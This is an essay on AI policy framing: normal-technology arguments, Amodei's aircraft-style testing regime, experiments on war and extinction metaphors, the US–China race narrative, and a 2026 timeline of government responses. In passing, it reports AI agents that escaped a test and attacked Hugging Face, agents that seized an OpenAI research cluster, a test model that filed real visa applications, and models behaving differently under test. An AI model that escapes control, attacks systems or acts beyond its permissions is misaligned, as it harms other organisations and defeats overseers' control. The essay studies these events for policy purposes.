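In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI needs emergency treatment. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it, and a reader can accept the description while doubting the prediction.

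Their argument relies on the time a technology takes to spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference distinguish the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the slower process in which people adopt those products and change how they work. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals may soon use such a product to make simple apps, but the larger effects come only when people and organisations adapt. If this is right, a new model can do very well in tests long before it changes the economy, and governments have more time than the test results suggest.

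Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to make society resilient enough to absorb failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, and expects their catchy label to cause some misunderstanding.

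The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about how much the labour market will change by 2035, but sees a gap in its logic. Gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, and it might still change what it means to be human more than any of them did. The essay accepts that the policy conclusions of *AI as Normal Technology* may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the United States must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

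A more practical objection is that slow adoption delays benefits more than it delays some harms. A hospital has to retrain staff, change its records and satisfy regulators before it can rely on an AI system, while a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without taking any of these steps. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to wait for any organisation to adapt. This objection weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more than their recommendation of resilience, because backups, faster security repairs and better disease surveillance are useful whether or not AI is a normal technology. However, resilience would help little against an irreversible loss of control.

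### Regulating AI like aircraft

In his June essay, Amodei argues that AI is currently best compared to cars, aircraft or drugs, which are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test for loss of control and for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to automate AI research in ways that speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would guard against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. The testers could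 work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security weaknesses convinced him that the risks had arrived.

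Vance had already objected to this kind of proposal in Paris. When a large company asks for safety rules, he wanted governments to ask whether the rules would serve the public or protect the company from competitors. That is a fair question about Anthropic, and officials can partly answer it by looking at who would bear the cost. A threshold based on computing power would spare most start-ups and fall mainly on the largest developers, though it could also burden a newcomer trying to catch up with them.

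The comparison with aircraft also has technical weaknesses. Amodei himself writes that AI models can behave differently in different circumstances, so testing might miss dangerous behaviour, whereas an aircraft behaves the same with an inspector on board. AI models can also be dangerous before release, unlike an aircraft in a hangar. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. The FAA's main power is to keep unsafe aircraft out of service. A similar power over AI releases would do little about a model that a company used internally, for example to build its successor. Some of the rules would have to apply during training.

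The pace of AI development is also a problem. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes over many decades, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. Testing a model for as long as drug approval takes would amount to a ban, while a test short enough to fit the companies' schedules might find only the problems that testers already know to look for. Amodei accepts that AI moves much faster than legislation, and that it could go from "an amusing toy" to something far more powerful in the time Congress takes to act.

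He also thinks the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He does not want to impose those measures yet, but he wants governments to prepare to respond faster. It would help to agree in advance which test results or incidents would trigger the stricter rules, because otherwise companies and officials would have to decide this in the middle of a crisis.

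Amodei has not given up wartime comparisons either. Discussing foreign policy later in the same essay, he likens AI to nuclear weapons and writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries. This policy could conflict with the safety regulation in his plan, because a president who feared losing such a lead might not let a regulator block the country's best model.

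## Does war language change what people and governments will do?

Amodei presumably used the image of swordsmen facing marines because he expected it to persuade people. In experiments on other topics, war language sometimes makes a problem seem more urgent, but the effect varies with the audience and does not always replicate. Its influence on governments is harder to measure because researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to hear different speeches.

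### Experiments on climate, crime and disease

In an experiment published in 2017, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau asked 3,000 Americans to read a short fictional news article online, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*. The article described a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change, and was otherwise identical. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own habits, for instance by using less heating and air conditioning.

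However, readers of the plain version mostly fell between the other two groups, so the experiment gives weaker evidence that war language works better than plain language than that it works better than race language. It also measured what people said they would do just after reading, which may differ from what they later did.

Hinić (2023) tried a similar test on 310 people for a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*. Her texts called climate change either a war or a "problem", and gave either ten or 100 years to deal with it. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline had a statistically significant effect on concern, urgency or willingness to act. With fewer than 80 readers for each version, she could easily have missed a small effect.

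The effect of war language also depends on the audience's politics. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes an American study in which war metaphors raised anxiety in both parties, especially among Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes to climate change. Francesca Panzeri and colleagues studied war language about covid in Italy. According to Hinić, their 2021 paper found that a metaphor has more effect on people whose opinions it already fits.

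A metaphor might also change which remedy people prefer. In experiments by Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, people who read that crime was a beast attacking a city were more likely to suggest tougher enforcement, while those who read that it was a virus were more likely to suggest prevention and social reform. But Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and did not find this effect.

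Research on cancer gives a more specific reason for caution. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz found in 2015 that calling cancer an enemy made people less willing to limit habits such as smoking and drinking, perhaps because holding back does not feel like fighting. If the same is true of AI, war language would suit a crash programme better than a pause. But another team found that enemy language made people worry more about skin cancer. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, reviewed cases like these and concluded that blanket claims about the usefulness of war language are misguided.

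There is stronger evidence that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same options described as deaths: 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. In 2014 a replication project with 36 samples found the effect again, at about half its original size.

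A politician who says that holding back on AI means certain defeat by China presents caution as a certain loss, as Tversky and Kahneman presented the safe option to their second group. Listeners might then be more willing to risk losing control of the technology. This is only a plausible extension of the finding, because the disease experiment involved known probabilities and no rival.

### Experiments on AI

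Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, while others read one warning about the dangers of racing. The articles did little to change support for military AI or for cooperation with China. The survey came four years before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

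Newer experiments mostly test warnings of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of AI.

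| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The two increases in the top row and the February increase in the second row were the only statistically significant changes after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. These changes are small, since 0.28 points is 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the top question, the June increase was not significant after the correction.

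Critics of extinction warnings could point to the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance, but it did not reappear in the larger June sample. In June, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they cannot show what years of such headlines would do.

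A longer discussion seems to change minds more, at least among people who choose to attend one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, and the audience was already far more worried than the general public.

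No published experiment seems to have tested the phrase "Manhattan Project" for AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came close by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four texts, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. But the texts had different authors and arguments, so a difference between the groups would not isolate the effect of race language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives one group a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks to society, which tests the effect of describing danger rather than of comparing AI to war.

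A direct test would show readers versions of an article that differed only in whether they called for a Manhattan Project, an emergency response, a race with China or a safety programme. Readers would then divide a fixed budget between getting ahead of China, preventing accidents and unrelated needs such as hospitals. This would distinguish a change in how urgent readers think the issue is from a change in what they want the government to do.

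### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price disputed it in *Big bang, low bar*. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the complaint in more detail, arguing that governments set up task forces for hypothetical future systems while laws on labour and surveillance fall behind.

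That complaint concerns institutions, so an experiment on individual readers cannot settle it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect, but leaves open whether extinction warnings influence agendas, funding and regulation. Any distraction would probably not show up in spending, because the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget in 2024 was too small to have displaced much. Legislators' time is scarcer, and a hearing about superintelligence takes a day that could have gone to surveillance.

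*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another step in the critics' argument, the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. ChatGPT's success may instead have caused the investment, and the faster development that followed may have caused the worry about extinction.

Some people who do fear extinction also avoid the subject and talk about job losses or terrorism instead, because they expect officials to find extinction a strange concern. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book discussed at Harvard, argues against this in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He thinks that listeners notice when someone argues for a concern that is not their main one, and that measures against deepfakes or terrorists would not stop a company from building superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead officials gradually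 from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

Soares recalls dinners in Washington at which other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and could exist within three years. Such stories show that frank talk does not always embarrass politicians. But officials who attend dinners about AI risk are probably more receptive than their colleagues, much like the audience at Harvard.

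Frank warnings can also provoke resistance to the proposed remedy. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes the investor Peter Thiel's warning that stories of existential threats, from AI or climate change, prepare the way for global tyranny. People who agree with him would see a call for a worldwide halt as confirmation of his warning.

Another danger is that listeners give up. *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) tested this with 1,542 people, who read a text that described climate change as a "cliff edge" or a "minefield". Either metaphor made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent, but only when the text gave people some part in what happened. AI may be different, because a reader can turn down the heating but has little control over an AI company. Still, the result suggests that a warning about extinction should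 include something that people or governments can do about it.

### Why worried voters may not insist on action

Most people tell pollsters they support regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which people in seven countries rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. The question did not mention any particular rule or what it would cost.

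Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. His summary leaves out the exact questions, and small changes in wording can change the results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that surveys consistently find more concern than excitement, but that many people choose "equally excited and concerned" when that option is available.

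Wiblin also says that AI was not among the top three issues in the November 2026 midterm elections, and was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against Trump's party. He wants Congress to slow AI development, so he has no obvious reason to play the issue down.

A politician cares how many votes an issue will change, which can be quite different from how many people agree. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 voters favour a safety rule and 200 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who backs the rule gains 16 votes and loses 20, a net loss of four. Companies that might lose money because of the rule can increase that net loss by paying for advertisements.

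More information about AI might not increase support for regulating it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about European Union rules, but this knowledge did not lead directly to support for legal requirements. Support depended more on whether they thought the current rules went far enough. A campaign that raises alarm about AI may therefore achieve little unless it also convinces people that existing laws are inadequate.

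### Who presents AI as a matter of national survival?

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and getting an audience to accept that claim. The Copenhagen School, the group of scholars who developed the theory, sees security as something people create through what they say rather than as an objective condition, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains. The speaker has to be credible, and the audience, such as the public or a legislature, has to accept both the threat and the exceptional response. The theory does not imply that the threat is false.

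In an April 2026 paper, *When the chips are down*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined how technology companies and investors promoted the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a companion article by one of them, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China published its AI plan. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. He applied the wartime comparison to China's supposed programme and used it to support a request for money.

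The table applies the theory to Altman's request and four later campaigns.

| Who made the claim | Audience | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Intelligence officials | Billions for OpenAI | One official decided it was "just being used as a sales pitch" |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Congress and the White House | More military AI spending and tighter export controls | Broad controls on chip exports in 2022, and a larger Pentagon AI budget |
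| Opponents of California's safety bill SB 1047, 2024 | Californians and their legislators | No compulsory safety tests | The legislature passed the bill, and the governor vetoed it |
| Supporters of a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate | Freedom from state regulation | Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill |
| Trump, 2025–26 | Congress | Money for the Genesis Mission | Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request |

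The China researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The last two rows suggest that this is an exaggeration. Almost all senators wanted to let states keep regulating, even though they had heard the China argument in strong terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, who held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules.

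The successes are also hard to attribute to the race narrative. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", but the governor's main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 proved the decision right, but R1 is very unlikely to have prompted the decision, since it was released the same day.

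The best-documented influence is on export controls. Transformer traces them partly to officials who had worked at the commission or at research centres worried about AGI, and had come to believe the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded some of those centres. Transformer is criticising its own main funder on this point, as the article discloses.

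People have used the race with China to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to slow China down, and Amodei supported them. Under Trump, Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology abroad. In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. The legal scholar Claire Boine argues that choosing a narrative is a form of governance. These cases suggest that the race narrative has a weaker influence than that, giving many policies a better chance of a hearing while other interests largely decide which policy each speaker uses it to support.

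The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Some of the people who use the framing surely believe in the threat, though they may also profit from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

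### Attention to rivals and attention to accidents

If security language makes governments pay attention to AI, they may focus on foreign rivals rather than accidents. American budgets are consistent with this. The Department of Defense's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, when the government's AI Safety Institute had about $10 million. But armed forces usually get more money than testing laboratories, and nobody knows what the institute would have received if politicians had never talked about China.

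A government can compete with China and address AI safety at the same time, as Biden's did. His administration restricted chip exports to China, created the safety institute and required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Some measures serve both purposes. Better protection of model weights, which Wiblin thinks Congress could require now, would keep a dangerous model from terrorists as well as from China.

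The two aims conflict most clearly over international cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international regulation, conservatives criticised him for associating with them. Trump's 2025 AI plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Researchers in both countries who want to share what they know about accidents therefore face accusations of helping the enemy.

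Public fear of AI does not necessarily lead to opposition to its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were somewhat more likely to support these uses, although the researchers had expected them to be opposed. The survey cannot explain why. Perhaps people who consider AI dangerous want their own army to have it first. If so, a campaign that only made AI seem more frightening could increase support for an arms race.

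Governments can also use security language for domestic regulation. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) counts 196 uses of it in the Chinese policy documents it analyses. Other prominent terms include "service provider", "content", "training" and "measures", which suggests that the documents are largely about what companies must do. Such rules may serve censorship as much as safety, but they do not need a foreign enemy. American campaigners who want the government to prevent accidents could likewise call AI a security problem without mentioning China. The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for that purpose because its founders were trying to beat Germany.

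## Do governments mobilise before a disaster or only after one?

The United States began mobilising for the Second World War about 18 months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1940, as Germany overran Western Europe, Roosevelt called for at least 50,000 warplanes a year, when the Army's air force had fewer than 5,000. So a government can start a wartime effort before anyone attacks it. But Roosevelt was responding to a disaster that had already struck France, and voters could see it in the newsreels. The government reacted far more slowly to Einstein's letter warning about the atomic bomb, which nobody had yet built.

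The early start did not bring early results. The economist William Janeway, whose father wrote the first comprehensive history of the industrial mobilisation, writes in *COVID-19 is Not World War II* (Project Syndicate, 2020) that Roosevelt created one agency after another, but none could settle whether the Army, the Navy, the allies or civilians should come first. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the Higgins shipyard gave up a contract for cargo ships because it could not get steel (Biddle and Biddle, *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic*, 2020). Roosevelt did not give decisive power to an Office of War Mobilization in the White House until 1943, according to *Responding to COVID-19* by Charles Maier and Ian Kumekawa. American factories built an average of 90,000 planes a year in 1943 and 1944.

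### Which shocks lead to action

| Emergency | Trigger | First big step | Fit with the danger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rearmament | German advance in Europe, then Pearl Harbor | Aircraft target in 1940, full production by 1943 | Good | Most controls on industry ended within two years of victory |
| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Two treaties within five months | Fair: they covered warnings and aid, not reactor design | Still in force |
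| Terrorism | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Congress authorised force within a week | Poor in the case of Iraq | More than 20 years |
| Covid | Pandemic, 2020 | Emergency spending within weeks | Good for vaccines, poor for masks and tests | Few lasting international arrangements |
| Climate change | No single event | Decades of gradual policy | Too small | Congress partly reversed it in 2025 |

The speed of the response does not depend much on how many people die. Covid killed more than seven million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet the Pandemic Agreement that governments later adopted has no binding commitments on sharing vaccines. Chernobyl killed far fewer people, but within five months governments had adopted one treaty on warning other countries of an accident and another on emergency help. The negotiators could start from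 guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) try to explain such differences in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House. They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to handle it. The 2008 financial crisis met all these conditions and led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. Covid met few of them, because governments argued about where the virus came from and blamed one another.

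WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, had a more limited effect. It infected over 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had the authority to act. These cases are all crises, and they provide little evidence about how often governments prevent one, because quietly averted disasters rarely become case studies.

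Covid also shows that leaders can talk about war without mobilising for one. President Emmanuel Macron told the French "We are at war" (Fortune, 2020), and many other leaders used similar language. Janeway objected in April 2020 that the pandemic had little in common with a wartime emergency apart from the shutdown of the civilian economy. The wartime government had to choose between huge competing orders, whereas officials in 2020 needed only a few obvious things, such as masks, ventilators and tests. Wartime factories had more orders than they could fill, while many businesses in 2020 had no income and needed financial support.

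Janeway thought this should have made the American government's task easier. The government already had the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 with the lessons of the war in mind. But federal agencies and 50 states bid against each other, and the price of an N95 mask rose from less than $1 to more than $6. President Trump used the act to order ventilators from General Motors only after weeks of debate, according to History News Network, and the company said it had already started work on them. Janeway was writing before the vaccine programme, which went much better. His complaint is still relevant to AI because it suggests that an emergency law does little to help officials who have not planned how to use it.

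Climate campaigners have asked for a wartime effort without waiting for a single great disaster. In 2019 supporters of the Green New Deal in the US Congress called for a mobilisation on a scale not seen since the Second World War. Congress approved about $370 billion of energy and climate spending in 2022, but spread over ten years this was less than 0.2% of GDP a year. In 2025 it ended many of the package's tax credits early.

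In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* (2013), Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf found useful precedents for raising money and moving workers into new industries, but thought the model had severe limitations because wartime governments did so much without democratic consent. Their plan assumed that a sudden climate disaster had already pushed governments to act, so even they did not rely on mobilisation starting before one.

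### What a shocked government reaches for

A government that acts quickly after a shock may act against the wrong danger. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) gives the American invasion of Iraq as an example, though Buck claims no expertise on the war. From 1997, a think tank called the Project for the New American Century had argued for removing Saddam Hussein. Its allies in George W. Bush's administration, including Vice-President Dick Cheney, were one faction among several, and Buck believes they could not have got their invasion before the attacks of September 2001.

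Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks of 11 September, but the attacks made it easier for officials who had long wanted to invade Iraq to argue for doing so. The attacks seemed to confirm their general view that hostile states and terrorists threatened Americans at home. Many of these officials sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to promote one. A commenter objects that Buck leaves out oil. If oil did matter, the attacks helped another interest that already existed, which fits the same pattern.

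Buck suggests that an AI disaster could similarly give more influence to people whose main worry is only loosely related to it. For example, if terrorists used AI to kill thousands, people who fear an AI takeover might gain influence. Their policies might still be bad or badly carried out.

The influence could also go to people who want fewer rules. Another commenter, Dylan Matthews, recalls the alarm over DeepSeek's R1 model. Some analysts argued that if a Chinese company could do so much with limited computing power, American export controls on chips mattered even more. But Matthews thinks the episode probably helped Nvidia's chief executive and others who opposed the controls, because it made Biden's policies look ineffective.

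People who want strong safety rules therefore can't count on a disaster to produce them. If the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected does happen, it could lead to a ban on open models, a trade war or new surveillance instead of a national project, depending on whom the president trusts at the time.

### Powers that stay

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed an authorisation to use force against those responsible. It was still in effect more than 20 years later, and presidents of both parties had used it against groups that did not exist in 2001. Congress also set expiry dates for several surveillance powers it granted that October, so keeping them required another vote. In 2006 it made most of them permanent.

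The Defense Production Act has lasted even longer. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and 70 years later Trump used it to help order ventilators. In 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use it against Anthropic. Officials can find new uses for an old emergency law, some much better than others, and they could do the same with a power to inspect AI models or shut down data centres. The treaties adopted after Chernobyl, though, are useful because they are still in force, so long life is not a fault in itself.

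Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an emergency measure still has a purpose. Much of the supposed evidence about Iraq's weapons was classified, so people outside the administration deferred to those who had seen it. With AI, companies hold most of the important information. Wiblin wants Congress to question their staff under oath, partly because he thinks OpenAI has not told the full story of an incident in which AI agents took over one of its research clusters.

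### The response in 2026

Wiblin thinks the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI.

The companies acted first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI had still released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Employees of AI companies also asked governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

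Governments followed in the autumn. On 25 September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Four days later, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton and gave it 120 days to make recommendations.

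In October, soon after the new arrangements began, Anthropic disclosed another incident, in which a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The White House responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). But the guidance that three federal agencies published about a week later was voluntary, and according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton's group was still considering whether to make reporting compulsory. Clayton did say that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

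In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House by an Associated Press estimate cited in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). AI was not the main reason they won. *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, emphasises prices, the war with Iran and corruption. Data centres mattered in some places, and Mint's *US midterm election results* lists voters' anger about them among the difficulties facing Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost his seat.

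The result makes AI legislation more likely but far from certain, because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 54 senators and 255 representatives, the Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. Wiblin expects that many Republicans to support measures such as better protection of model weights, but not rules that would slow the companies down. He suggests attaching other measures to bills that Trump can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill.

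Progress since the elections has been modest. Days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the incident channel was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

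On 3 December the companies that had signed the accord accepted deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will each set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

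Anthropic has gone further on its own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

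### How far this is from a mobilisation

The government did fairly well on the speed of its announcements. The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. One of its planned controls is meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is close to what went wrong in July.

Spending on the response is far below a wartime share of GDP. The companies are to hire their own auditors, and Wiblin still lists proper funding for the government's AI testing centre as something Congress should try to secure.

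The 2026 response also relies mostly on existing legal powers. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The War Production Board could tell a car maker to stop making cars, but no official in the 2026 response has comparable authority over a company's decision to train a model.

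Clayton's group is set to last 120 days, and he and his three vice-chairs all have other senior government jobs. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Democratic representative Lori Trahan criticising the group for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. Roosevelt's early agencies were also weak and confused, so a poor start does not rule out something stronger. But the war put pressure on Roosevelt to strengthen them, and AI incidents have so far done much less damage.

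In some other measures from the same months, as with Iraq, officials pursued aims they already had. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as meant to coordinate enforcement and protect American AI from misuse, with foreign states and criminal organisations among its main concerns. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains as part of the Pax Silica initiative. Jacob Helberg, the former commissioner who said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, signed the initiative's founding document for the State Department in December 2025. Both measures may be worthwhile, but neither would have stopped an American company's agents from attacking another company.

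### Preparing for the next shock

Wiblin guesses that overcoming Trump's veto would take another warning shot, a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe that could prompt governments to act. He wants people to draft good legislation now, because willingness to act could suddenly be 10 or 100 times greater. He also expects legislators who know little about AI to join the debate, and thinks an angry public might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. He guesses that campaigners would unite around the slogan "ban superintelligence". Someone would then have to write a legal definition of superintelligence within a few weeks, which is a good reason to try drafting one beforehand.

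Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar proposal for international agreements. Diplomats would settle the main obligations, the wording and the methods of enforcement in advance, and divide the text into modules so that governments could adopt the parts that suited a particular crisis. Existing bodies would handle as much of the enforcement as possible. One precedent is the phase-out of HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. The United States had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it, and those governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016 without waiting for a disaster.

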